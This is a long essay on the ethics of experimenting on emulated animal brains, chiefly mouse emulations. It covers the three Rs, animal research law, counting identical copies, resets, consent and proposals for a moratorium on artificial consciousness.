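Most animal research rules build on the three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. Savulescu's *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals* summarises them as replacing sentient animals with other models where possible, reducing the number of animals to what the statistics require, and refining techniques so that the animals suffer less.

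**Replacement.** An emulated mouse could replace a living one in experiments, and IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, calls an emulation "the ideal lab animal". Under the principle of analogy, though, the emulation may also be sentient, so a committee would have to consider replacing it too. A study of how mice process smells, for example, might need only a model of the smell circuits, with no pain pathways and no behaviour.

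**Reduction.** Researchers use groups of living mice because mice differ. An emulation that always starts from the same saved state doesn't vary in that way. If the software contains no randomness, every run with the same input gives the same result, and the second run adds nothing. If it does contain randomness, the runs differ, but they all describe one mouse. Suppose a laboratory emulates $m$ different mice and runs each one $n$ times. The standard error, which measures how far the laboratory's average is likely to be from the true average for all mice, is

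$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between mice and $\sigma_r$ is the spread between runs of the same mouse. Take invented values of 20 and 10. Ten thousand runs of one emulated mouse give a standard error of 20, because the repeated runs shrink only the second term. A single run of each of ten emulated mice gives about 7. In the painkiller study from the start of this report, almost all of the ten thousand runs would therefore be a waste if the aim was to learn about mice in general.

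So the duty to reduce can limit the study before anyone decides whether ten thousand runs are ten thousand pains or one. This duty matters more for software than for living animals, because extra runs are so easy to add. An article in the Harvard Political Review points out that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones, and if the virtual animals suffer, the total could easily exceed the suffering in ordinary laboratories. Reduction would also push laboratories to copy more mice, and each new copy requires another mouse's brain.

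**Refinement.** Sandberg's suggestions of virtual painkillers and omitted pain systems are both refinements. In a model like Shiu and colleagues' fly, a programmer could make a crude painkiller by setting the weight of every connection from the pain-sensing neurons to zero, so that they could fire without affecting anything else. A closer copy of a real drug would make neurons with opioid receptors harder to excite, but a wiring map doesn't show which neurons have them. Disconnecting only the neurons that produce the flinch would leave the emulation motionless and possibly still in pain, like a surgical patient given a muscle relaxant but no anaesthetic.

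The builder of an emulation can easily leave out the nerves that detect damage to the tail, but removing the pain system from the brain is much harder. A mammal's brain has no single pain centre, and the regions involved also contribute to fear, attention and learning, so removing all of them would produce a different animal. Omitting only the nerves might not prevent pain, since people who have lost a limb often still feel pain in it. An emulated brain with no body could conceivably have a similar problem.

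Savulescu thinks that scientists harm an existing animal if they alter it so that it can't feel pain, on the assumption that it will injure itself or end up in a more crowded cage. An emulation faces neither danger unless somebody programs it in, so this objection is much weaker for software.

Resetting the emulation after a painful run removes the mouse's memory of the pain and any fear it has learned. That has some value, but it doesn't count as a painkiller, because the mouse has already felt the pain, if it can feel any.

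### Weighing the benefits

A laboratory could follow all three Rs, using the fewest runs and the best virtual painkillers, and still run a pointless experiment. Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia proposed six principles to fill this gap. According to Savulescu, they thought the three Rs lacked general moral principles, dealt inadequately with costs and benefits to people, and did not amount to a full programme for protecting animals. Three of the six principles concern the benefit of the research, and three concern the animal's welfare.

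| Principle | For a living mouse | For an emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative method | Use animals only if no other method would do | Emulate the whole brain only if a smaller model would not do |
| Expected net benefit | Expected benefits to people must exceed the costs and risks to people | Include the chance that the emulation predicts real mice badly |
| Sufficient value to justify harm | The benefit must be large enough to justify the harm to the animals | Include possible suffering in failed versions as well as the final one |
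| No unnecessary harm | Cause no harm that the study doesn't need | Use virtual painkillers and stop each run as early as possible |
| Basic needs | Meet the animal's needs unless the study justifies an exception | Provide a suitable virtual body and surroundings |
| Upper limits to harm | Avoid severe, prolonged suffering except in extraordinary cases | Limit how strong the pain signals are and how long they last in simulated time |

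The principle of basic needs adds the most. Beauchamp and DeGrazia's list includes food, rest, stimulation, room to move and, for social species, company. A researcher could deprive an emulated mouse of some of these without doing anything painful to it, for example by leaving it running overnight in an empty virtual space. If the emulation includes the circuits for hunger but no stomach, the mouse might be hungry the whole time. Feeding it would mean supplying the signals that a full stomach sends to the brain. In Gizmodo, Sandberg also brings up the quality of life of virtual animals, so he doesn't treat pain as the only thing to avoid.

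The rules of animal research are harder to extend to death. Beauchamp and DeGrazia say it is controversial whether avoiding premature death is a basic need. Savulescu thinks that an animal with little self-consciousness loses less by dying early because it has fewer expectations for the future. On that view, deleting an emulated mouse painlessly would matter much less than hurting it. The laboratory can also stop the program and keep the file, which no rule for living mice covers.

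Savulescu admires the six principles but warns that they depend on judgement. Even the rule against unnecessary harm allows harm that nobody could reasonably avoid, and deciding what is reasonable means weighing human interests against animal ones. He complains that committees now do much of this weighing by intuition.

To improve on that, he suggests asking what rules you would want if you were going to be reincarnated and didn't know whether you would come back as a person who benefits from research or as an animal in the laboratory. The test works well for living mice, but applying it to an emulated mouse assumes that there is something it is like to be one. If there isn't, nobody could come back as the emulation, and the test gives no reason to protect it.

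### What the law counts as an animal

Animal research law in the European Union, Britain and the United States has no rules for emulated animals. The EU's Directive 2010/63 covers live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed themselves and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects "any living vertebrate other than man and any living cephalopod". Bostrom notes that every British project that experiments on these animals must have a licence.

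Both laws protect a living laboratory mouse. They don't protect a fly, because it is neither a vertebrate nor a cephalopod, or an emulated mouse, because it is not a live animal in any ordinary sense. Under the British Act, an animal counts as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. A mouse therefore loses its protection about when technicians start turning its brain into data.

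American law has more gaps. The Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, rabbits and some other warm-blooded animals, but it excludes rats and mice bred for research. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that researchers use these species most. A separate US Public Health Service policy covers all live vertebrates in research that the service funds. A private company that works only with laboratory-bred mice may therefore fall outside both.

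European law already includes much of what Beauchamp and DeGrazia wanted. The directive requires authorities to weigh a project's expected harm against its expected benefits, and it prohibits, with narrow exceptions, procedures likely to cause severe and lasting pain that nobody can relieve. It also requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. A good enough mouse emulation would presumably count as such a method, so researchers would be legally required to use it instead of the mouse but would have no legal duty to treat it well.

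Legislators have widened these laws before. Britain added the common octopus in 1993, and the EU included all cephalopods in its 2010 directive because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain. This supports the middle position, because lawmakers protected new kinds of animal for the same reason they already protected others. British ministers can extend the Act to other invertebrates by order, but Parliament would probably have to amend it to cover emulations, because they are software.

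A law extending these rules to emulations would need careful drafting. If it protected any emulation of a protected animal's brain, it would cover a very crude model whose makers had copied the wiring from a real mouse, but not the model of mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, whose builders didn't copy a particular mouse, or any later model built the same way. Legislators would need to specify a minimum fidelity or a list of brain functions, and to know which features matter for sentience.

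Extending the law by analogy also extends its gaps. Living flies have no legal protection, so none of the fly emulations made so far would have any either. MacSurfer's article treats this as a reason not to worry much about worm and insect emulations. But if the law is wrong to leave living flies unprotected, applying the same rule to emulations would repeat the mistake.

Chomanski doubts that extending the Animal Welfare Act would do much for emulated animals. Legislators could leave out some emulated species, as they left out mice, and he cites scholars who think officials already underenforce the Act. Research review boards are another option, but he finds little solid evidence that they protect research subjects. He suggests letting people sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages. That would pay people to look for abuse, but he admits it would also give them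 an interest in abuse taking place.

These are good reasons to design the institutions carefully but weak reasons to have none. Chomanski himself quotes the philosopher John Basl, who argues that researchers are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare without oversight. However, enforcement would be harder for software than for mice. An inspector can visit an animal house, but Sandberg warns, in a passage Chomanski quotes, that anyone with access to an emulation can copy it without leaving a trace.

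### The animals used to build an emulation

Researchers will have used many living animals long before they run a mouse emulation. Mapping a brain kills the animal, and setting the model's parameters requires recordings from other, living animals. In *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Sloat quotes Sandberg telling a conference, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Sloat also reports that Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals whose nervous systems biologists know well, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to vertebrates such as mice.

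Existing rules work quite well here, because the mice are alive and European and British law already protects them. The difficulty is weighing the harm to these mice against the possible benefits. Supporters of emulation can argue that killing mice now will spare many more later. Suppose that building the emulation takes 5,000 mice and that each later study spares 50 (both figures are invented). The project would need 100 such studies just to offset the mice it used. It would spare none if the emulation never became accurate enough to replace living animals, and Sloat notes that the experiments may well lead to nothing.

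A committee could reasonably approve some of this work anyway, because a brain map is useful to neuroscientists even if nobody ever runs it. It should be much more sceptical of a project justified mainly by the animals it will save one day. And if emulated mice can suffer, moving experiments into software doesn't remove all the harm the project was supposed to prevent.

### Faulty early emulations

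The first mouse emulations will almost certainly have serious faults. A single assumption can change how an emulation behaves. In the fly model, for example, bitter tastes suppress feeding only if glutamate is assumed to inhibit neurons. If the builders of a mouse emulation treated a class of inhibitory neurons as excitatory, activity could spread out of control, much as it does in a seizure. They would have modeled a sick mouse without intending to, and there might be no living mouse with the same illness.

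According to *Does whole brain emulation entail…*, an emulation may inherit neurological or mental problems from the original brain, or its makers may introduce them by mistake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Sloat quotes, compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe cognitive disabilities. He argues that the machines would suffer from their defects and would have no representatives on any ethics committee.

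Sandberg's replies cover part of the problem. He recognises in Gizmodo that flawed emulations might have lives not worth having, and in MacSurfer's article he suggests treating seizure-like activity as a warning sign. That resembles what laboratories call a humane endpoint, a sign chosen in advance, such as severe weight loss, at which researchers must stop an experiment or kill the animal. An emulation's makers can monitor every neuron and have the program stop within a fraction of a simulated second. But constant distress could be harder to spot than a seizure, because the emulation's overall activity could look normal and its makers might have no healthy recording detailed enough to reveal the difference.

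He also writes, in a passage that MercatorNet quotes, that if it would be wrong to let the biological person die, it would be wrong to switch off a faulty emulation of that person. Laboratories could then accumulate "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. The case of mice is easier because researchers may kill a suffering laboratory mouse, and often must. By analogy, they could stop the emulation of a suffering mouse, and would sometimes have to.

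The number of faulty versions may be a bigger problem. Builders of a complex model typically try many settings and discard the ones that work badly. Koene (2025) lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations among the field's key issues. A committee that reviews animal experiments normally approves a procedure and a number of animals. For an emulation, it would have to approve a search through thousands of possible mice, most of them defective. It could require the builders to test each circuit separately before connecting the whole brain, and to limit the first full runs to milliseconds. Both conditions are ordinary refinement, but the committee could not use evidence from living animals to determine how long a defective emulation can safely run.

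### When the emulation works well

Making the emulation more accurate solves many of these problems but creates another. MercatorNet gives the example of a researcher who tests a new drug on an emulated hamster to see whether it causes pain, nausea or dizziness. The test is useful only if the emulation reproduces whatever causes those reactions in a real hamster. The better it does so, the more reason there is to think it might feel sick. Giving the emulation a virtual painkiller would protect it but could spoil the test.

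The conflict is severe in research on pain, nausea, fear or depression, because the features that make the emulation valuable are largely the ones that might make it suffer. It is less severe in research on navigation, where researchers can leave out as much of the pain system as the task allows. Researchers testing whether a drug damages the liver don't need an emulated brain at all.

In the talk that IEET summarises, Sandberg suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. This is consistent, but it gives up one of the main attractions of emulated animals, the hope of doing experiments that nobody should do on living ones. The remaining advantages are mostly practical. Researchers could stop a run instantly, observe every neuron and avoid repeating a test whose result they already had.

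The principle also has an odd result when researchers must choose between a living mouse and an emulated one. Suppose a painful but important test would work equally well on either. Researchers have strong evidence that living mice feel pain and only a suspicion that the emulation might, so most people would want them to use the emulation. But a rule that treats the two alike gives them no reason to prefer it. The principle therefore works better as a limit on what a laboratory may do to an emulation than as a way of choosing between subjects. Choosing requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the emulation is to feel anything, and Sandberg designed the principle for people who don't have one.

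## The case that emulation needs new moral thinking

Sandberg's principle tells a laboratory to treat an emulated mouse as it would a living one. But nobody can make a thousand copies of a living mouse, pause it for the weekend, or return it to the exact state it was in an hour ago. Some philosophers think these differences cause trouble for moral theory as well as for the analogy with animals. Their argument has three steps:

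1. People developed their moral theories, and the intuitions they use to test them, for beings that nobody could copy, pause, reset, edit or speed up.
2. Because of those limits, people rarely had to ask how to count individuals, how to measure the length of a harm, or whether someone's wishes are really their own.
3. Once the limits go, the theories give no answer to these questions, or they give answers that conflict.

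Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. They focus mostly on minds at least as capable as a person's, but many of the same difficulties arise for an emulated mouse. Bostrom also holds that substrate is morally irrelevant. The two positions are compatible, because someone can be sure that an emulated mouse's pain matters as much as a living mouse's and still not know how much pain a given experiment causes.

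### Intuitions outside their usual range

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare moral intuition with common-sense physics, which works well for picking berries and throwing stones but fails for very small or very fast things. Moral intuition developed when only humans could reason at a human level, and when people differed from one another only within certain bounds. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore expect it to be wrong, contradictory or unstable in cases such as an intelligent AI that its makers designed to be a cheerfully suicidal slave.

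When common sense fails in physics, people can rely on a well-tested theory instead. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that ethics has anything similar, because philosophers test moral theories partly against intuitions. Many reject utilitarianism because it seems to require people to give everything to a "utility monster", Robert Nozick's imaginary creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose. If intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable, this is a poor reason to reject utilitarianism. But the theory's supporters also rely on intuitions, so doubts about intuitions don't prove them right.

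Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a partial solution, which is that rightness may be a little like colour. On one view of colour, a thing is brown if ordinary people would see it as brown in normal conditions. Similarly, an act might be right if people who thought about it carefully enough would tend to judge it right. There would then be a limit to how badly people could go wrong when thinking at their best, and different societies might settle on different rules for strange minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think some moral facts would remain true through any upheaval, such as that it would be a disaster to create large numbers of human-like AIs just to torture, enslave and kill them for trivial reasons.

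The comparison with physics applies less to a mouse emulation than to most of their examples. A faithful copy of a mouse's brain is a familiar kind of mind. If it feels pain, it presumably feels roughly what a mouse feels, and people have plenty of practice in thinking about that. The unfamiliar part is what its owner can do with the file, and some of those operations raise much harder moral problems than others.

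### Counting copies

Utilitarians add up good and bad experiences. They don't need a rule for counting them in living animals, because a thousand mice in pain obviously means a thousand pains. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. Someone could know every physical fact about both brains without knowing the answer.

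Bostrom argues that a brain and its copy have two experiences rather than one, and part of his case is moral. If copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy. Bostrom treats this implication as a reason to believe that the copy does add pain. Someone who thinks there is only one experience could accept the implication, so the argument will mainly convince people who already find that implication absurd.

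Counting experiences gets harder inside a single computer. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on two processors and compare the results to catch errors. If a laboratory did this while an emulation was in pain, it is unclear whether the pain would double. According to *Quantity of experience*, the number of identical experiences can be a fraction when a system has unreliable components or is only partly parallel. It is hard to see how a review committee would record a fractional number of pains.

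In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019), a physicist at Cambridge, considers what copies are worth. Kent imagines a 21-year-old called Alice who is about to die of a disease that has spared her brain. Programmers can scan her brain and run the rest of her life in software $N$ times, or they can scan $N$ different patients and run each life once. All the lives are equally good, and none affects anything outside its own computer. There is no randomness, so every run of Alice's life is identical. If each life has value $V$, both options are worth $NV$. Running Alice's life repeatedly needs only one scan, so a planner who simply adds up the values should choose that option.

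Kent considers two ways of resisting this conclusion. On the view he calls replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing. On the weaker view, replication inferiority, $N$ runs of Alice are worth less than $N$ different lives. He finds the weaker view hard to reject. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less good than one with a billion different people, and he says he would feel little gratitude for a promise to repeat an extra year of his life exactly. It also seems unfair to give Alice $N$ lives and everyone else none. But he doesn't claim to have a fully satisfactory answer and isn't aware of anyone who does.

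Kent's examples are all good lives, and most of his reasons for discounting copies don't apply to pain. A billion identical Alices may be dull, but dullness doesn't make repeated pain less bad. Fairness is a reason against discounting, since giving all the pain to one mouse seems, if anything, worse than sharing it out.

One of his reasons does apply to pain. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then perhaps the number of machines makes no difference, and all the runs amount to a single experience. Kent adds that even counting machines is difficult, because one could regard a single computer as several by dividing each of its wires. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but they tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as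 much" conscious experience as one. So even people who agree that software can feel pain may disagree about how much pain a thousand copies feel.

Discounting exact copies also raises a problem about near copies. Suppose a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in what Alice sees during one of her lives. If exact copies counted once and near copies counted in full, this change would add as much value as a whole new life. Kent concludes that anyone who discounts exact copies must discount near copies by almost as much. Doing so would require a measure $d(L, L')$ of how different two lives are and a rule for how much less a set of lives is worth when the lives differ only slightly, and nobody has either.

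A rule that discounts near copies would be hard to confine to software. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is really much different from another's, and he warns that people could use such measures to dehumanise groups they dislike. This is a good reason to be wary of the rule, because adopting it for emulations could also lead people to value living animals less.

### A painful minute on a thousand computers

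An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. A laboratory makes 1,000 identical copies of a mouse emulation and gives each the same painful stimulus once. Each copy experiences the stimulus for 60 seconds, but because the emulations run 100 times faster than a living brain, it lasts 0.6 seconds by the laboratory's clock. If the emulation feels pain just as a mouse does, how much suffering has the laboratory caused?

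| | Identical copies count once | Every copy counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Clock time** | 0.6 seconds | 600 seconds |
| **Experienced time** | 60 seconds | 60,000 seconds |

The largest figure, nearly 17 hours, is 100,000 times the smallest. Four utilitarians could agree on every physical fact about the trial, agree that the mouse is sentient, and still give these four answers. There are also answers in between. If each further copy counted for half as much as the one before, the total in experienced time would be

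$$60\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) \approx 120 \text{ seconds},$$

and it would stay at about 120 seconds if the laboratory ran a million copies.

The clock-time answers are the easiest to reject. If they were right, the laboratory could cut the suffering by 99 per cent by buying computers 100 times as fast, even though the mouse wouldn't notice any difference. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They say elsewhere that subjective time seems to be the correct measure of how much well-being a longer life contains.

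Different kinds of mind are harder to compare. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* points out that small animals with fast metabolisms, and future digital persons, may experience time very differently from people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the objective or the experienced length of a good or bad experience matters. But emulation doesn't create this problem, because if a minute feels longer to a mouse than to a person, that is true of living mice as well as emulated ones.

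Speed does cause a practical problem. If the emulation runs at 100 times normal speed, a technician who takes two seconds to notice the mouse's distress and press a button will be too late to prevent any of it, so only an automatic stop would help.

The laboratory could then reset every copy to its state before the trial. As with a single mouse, this can't undo the pain, so none of the figures in the table changes. But if each mouse would otherwise have spent an hour in distress afterwards, the reset prevents a lot of suffering, perhaps far more than the trial caused. Hospitals already face a similar issue with sedatives that leave patients awake during a procedure but unable to remember it. Few people would say that forgetting the pain makes it acceptable to hurt them.

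It's less clear what happens to the mice themselves. The reset erases a minute of each copy's life, which one could describe as 1,000 mice dying or as one mouse forgetting a minute. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a person is a new person or the same person running in a second place. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, all with full memories of life before the split. They think killing one of the five ten minutes later seems less of a tragedy than killing a being that had never split. On their view, the loss from a reset would be fairly small after a minute but would presumably grow as the copies led longer and more varied lives.

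Resetting an emulated person would also undermine consent. A human volunteer who turns down a painful study remembers refusing and can be suspicious when the researcher asks again. A researcher could reset an emulated volunteer after each refusal, reword the request and keep going until the answer was yes. The version that finally agreed would have no memory of refusing. Each conversation might follow the usual rules for informed consent, but the process as a whole would get around them. This is a serious problem for Kantians and contractualists, who put a lot of weight on what people agree to.

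### Pausing and deletion

On a common view, death is bad for a being because it takes away the life the being would otherwise have had. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a company could create digital minds that are psychologically mature and able to live for a very long time, then replace them as soon as a better version comes out. If dying young is worse for those who could have lived long, such minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources needed to keep them running. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly compare an 80-year-old woman who has ten years left with her artificial twin, who has a thousand, and think the twin's death would arguably be more tragic.

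A laboratory mouse lives for about two years, but an emulated one could in principle run for centuries. Someone who thinks a mouse's painless death hardly matters might therefore have to take deleting its emulation more seriously. But Savulescu points out that a mouse has few expectations for the future, which would also be true of the emulation and would make its loss smaller.

A laboratory could also store the emulation instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced AI systems permanently store enough information to reconstruct them later, and suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this. That seems a sensible precaution, but storage does the mouse no good if nobody ever restarts it. On the common view of death, storing the mouse would then take away just as much life as deleting it. Laboratories would need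 rules about who pays for storage and who decides when to restart an emulation, but they wouldn't need a new account of why death is bad.

### Editing what a mind wants

Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers could make this trivially easy by creating a mind that wants only a certain red button to be pressed at least once, or at least fourteen stars to exist. Defenders of the theory could add conditions, such as counting only reasonable preferences, or only those the mind endorses on reflection and has feelings about. Shulman and Bostrom think programmers could probably satisfy most of these conditions too.

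Suppose a programmer edits the emulated mouse so that it seeks out tail pinches. If all that matters is whether an animal gets what it wants, it's hard to say what is wrong with pinching it. A utilitarian who cares only about how experiences feel would ask whether the pinch still hurts. These two theories usually agree about living mice, which avoid pinches because they hurt, but can disagree about the edited one.

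The strength of a preference is another difficulty. Decision theorists represent what someone wants with a utility function $u$, which gives a higher number to an option the person likes more. But if $a$ is any positive number and $b$ is any number at all,

$$v = au + b$$

describes exactly the same choices. A preference therefore counts as strong or weak only in comparison with others in the same mind, and to compare two minds people need something more. Shulman and Bostrom note that some methods deal with this by giving every mind an equal say, but a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a person. With other people, we rely partly on emotion, which is some guide because human beings are built alike. A programmer could make an emulation act more desperate without making it want anything more.

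Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds if someone can engineer a mind to consent, or copy one unusually compliant individual to form an exploited underclass. They think people should try not to create a mind whose life will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. They also suggest saving a copy of a digital mind before any change, so that the saved version can examine the results and veto them. That could work well for an emulated person, but an emulated mouse couldn't assess the change, so a committee would have to do it.

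Shulman and Bostrom are fairly relaxed about designing the preferences of new minds, partly because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and there may be no obvious default. That reason doesn't apply to an emulation, because the scanned brain supplies the default. A programmer who edits an emulated mouse replaces preferences it already had, so the edit needs a stronger justification than choosing preferences for an AI designed from scratch.

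### The argument that copyable minds matter less

Some people agree that software differs from animals in all these ways, and conclude instead that it has a different moral status, or none.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He uses this rule to explain why it is wrong to murder, to hunt a species to extinction or to burn the Library of Alexandria. Under the same rule, deleting the last copy of an emulated human brain would be murder. But if other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, and the deletion is "at worst like property damage". He likes this rule because it doesn't require anyone to know whether an emulation is conscious.

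That advantage is also the rule's main weakness for laboratories. Because the rule is about loss, it gives hardly any reason to object to the painful trial on 1,000 copies, which destroys almost nothing that the laboratory can't restore. A laboratory would need another rule to cover pain.

The contrast with living brains is also uncertain. Aaronson conjectures that nobody can copy a human brain perfectly, because the copy would require quantum information that physics doesn't allow anyone to duplicate. He is sceptical of the conjecture and says experiments could refute it. If they did, living people could in principle have backups as well, and by the same rule, killing a person who had one would be "at worst like property damage". Most people would probably take that as a reason to reject the rule.

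Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, goes further and denies that software can have consciousness or moral status at all. Belrose contrasts programs, which people can copy, reset and repeat endlessly, with living things, which change irreversibly. Belrose also argues from consequences. Shulman and Bostrom write that if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. Belrose fears that such reasoning would lead people to replace humanity with software, and therefore rejects the principles behind it, that neither what a mind is made of nor how it came into existence affects its moral status.

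Belrose's examples don't refute those principles, though. The substrate principle applies only to things that function alike and have the same experiences, so it doesn't matter that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks, since a breadstick bridge would collapse. Belrose is right that only history distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect counterfeit, but a banknote has no experiences. It's much less plausible that a pain would matter less because of how the creature feeling it came to exist.

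The argument from the unwelcome consequence is better, and Shulman and Bostrom take it seriously. They propose a compromise in which humans keep a small share of a vastly richer world's resources. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, even 0.01 per cent might be at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. People may find this unsatisfying, but that doesn't make the conclusion false. Whether software can feel pain doesn't depend on how much people would have to give up if it could.

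The link between copyability and consciousness is also weak. If someone invented a machine that could duplicate and reset living people, they would still feel pain after it was switched on. Belrose could reply that copyability is only a symptom of the real problem, which is that a program fully controls what the software does. That may be right, but it is a claim about what consciousness requires and needs its own evidence.

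### Old disputes in a new setting

A defender of existing theory can argue that none of these puzzles began with emulation. Nozick published the utility monster in 1974. In 1984 Derek Parfit discussed a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. As Kent explains, Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither replica would be the original person. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff argued that a single person would have the experiences of both duplicates. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to add up benefits and harms and about what makes someone the same person over time, so emulation may only give them new examples.

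Philosophers had much the same argument about computers in general. James Moor argued in 1985 that computers are special because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. In *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) claimed that computers had created some moral problems that would not otherwise exist. His evidence was that people couldn't find satisfactory analogies outside computing, and he thought this forced them to discover new moral values and principles. Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, describes the alternative view that these are familiar moral issues in a new form.

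Maner had a professional reason to prefer his answer. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a version of the same paper, Maner (1996) says that computer ethics needs a unique domain to last as a separate field. That doesn't make him wrong, and the trial on 1,000 copies passes his test quite easily. Hurting 1,000 living mice isn't a good analogy because they are all different, and neither is hurting one mouse 1,000 times, because it would remember. Wiping its memory each time comes closer, but the pains would still come one after another.

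But the lack of a good analogy shows less than Maner thought. *Foundational issues in information ethics* describes a stronger claim, that existing first principles don't cover some problems, so even a perfectly intelligent observer couldn't solve them with those principles alone. People can be bad at applying a principle that does cover a case. Shulman and Bostrom mostly call for changes to norms and institutions, and they find some of these by asking what people would do if humans had the same abilities. If people could duplicate themselves at will, for example, a country would probably change its constitution to stop them winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making them share one vote with their copies. Such a rule would be new, but it would follow from the concern for political equality that people already have.

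Existing theories can mostly deal with the speed of an emulation, its deletion, and the pain in a run that someone later resets, once people replace clock time with experienced time and stop treating every shutdown as a death.

Consent is a harder problem, because the usual rules assume that researchers can't erase a refusal or choose what a volunteer wants. With an emulated person, they could do both. Philosophers have long worried about people who learn to accept oppression, but oppressors have never had such precise control. Theories that rely on consent or preferences therefore need an account of which versions of a mind have the authority to speak for it. This matters much more for emulated people than for emulated mice, since researchers don't ask mice for consent.

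The best candidate for a gap in moral theory is how to count copies. If there is a fact about how many experiences 1,000 identical copies have, a perfectly intelligent observer would know it, and utilitarians could do the sum. But if there is no such fact, as the puzzles about divided wires and duplicate processors may suggest, someone has to choose a counting rule, and utilitarianism's instruction to add up all the suffering doesn't include one. Nobody had to choose a rule for living animals, because the rival rules practically always gave the same total.

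A laboratory can usually avoid the problem with exact copies, because the duty to reduce already rules out the 999 redundant runs, however much their suffering counts. But if the software contains some randomness, the runs differ slightly and may be worth doing. Kent's argument about near copies then applies, and the suffering could be anything from a little over 60 seconds to 60,000 seconds. A committee weighing an experiment's harm against its benefits, as European law requires for living mice, would need to know how much suffering to count.

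## The case for waiting

A committee that can't work out how much suffering an experiment would cause could refuse to approve it for now. Some philosophers recommend that the whole field wait, but they don't all mean the same thing by waiting.

A halt could last until a fixed date. Anyone could check whether the date had passed, so laboratories couldn't dispute it, but it might pass before anyone had learned anything. A halt could also last until people know more about sentience, which might never happen. Or it could last until safeguards exist, such as a review board with authority over software, which a government could set up without first solving the problem of consciousness. A halt that lasted until there was an ethical consensus might well be permanent, since people still disagree about experiments on living mice.

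Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, wants a halt until 2050, or "until we know what we are doing". Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, want developers to hold off until they have an adequate plan for keeping artificial minds safe and treating them well. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, wants answers and oversight by a certain stage but doesn't ask for a halt. None of them makes general agreement a condition.

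### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger assumes that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, and that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Artificial consciousness carries that risk, and nobody can calculate how large it is, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or a theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware. He concludes that taking the risk is unethical.

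He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in experiences that the beings having them would avoid if they could. He thinks evolution has already caused one such explosion by filling the planet with animals that suffer. Conscious machines could cause another, and these machines might eventually outnumber people. He estimates that at most a few million people, mainly researchers and policymakers, will ever have a real influence on whether this happens. Many of them are alive now, which he thinks gives them an unusually heavy responsibility.

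Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He had already recommended a moratorium to European politicians in his chapter of *Should we fear* (2018). Researchers would keep reassessing the risk during the ban, and their findings could lead governments to lift it early or extend it. He doesn't explain why he chose 2050.

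He writes about AI and "post-biotic" systems rather than brain emulation, but the field he wants to ban includes modelling conscious systems on artificial hardware. The ban would cover a complete mouse emulation if its makers knew it might be conscious. Slicing and photographing a mouse's brain creates no artificial experience, although a strict regulator might say that mapping a brain in order to emulate it "indirectly" risks creating one. The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem, because a company that sincerely believes software can't feel anything isn't knowingly taking the risk. The ban would therefore be weakest against the people least inclined to look for signs of suffering. It would close that gap if it also covered risks that a reasonable researcher would suspect.

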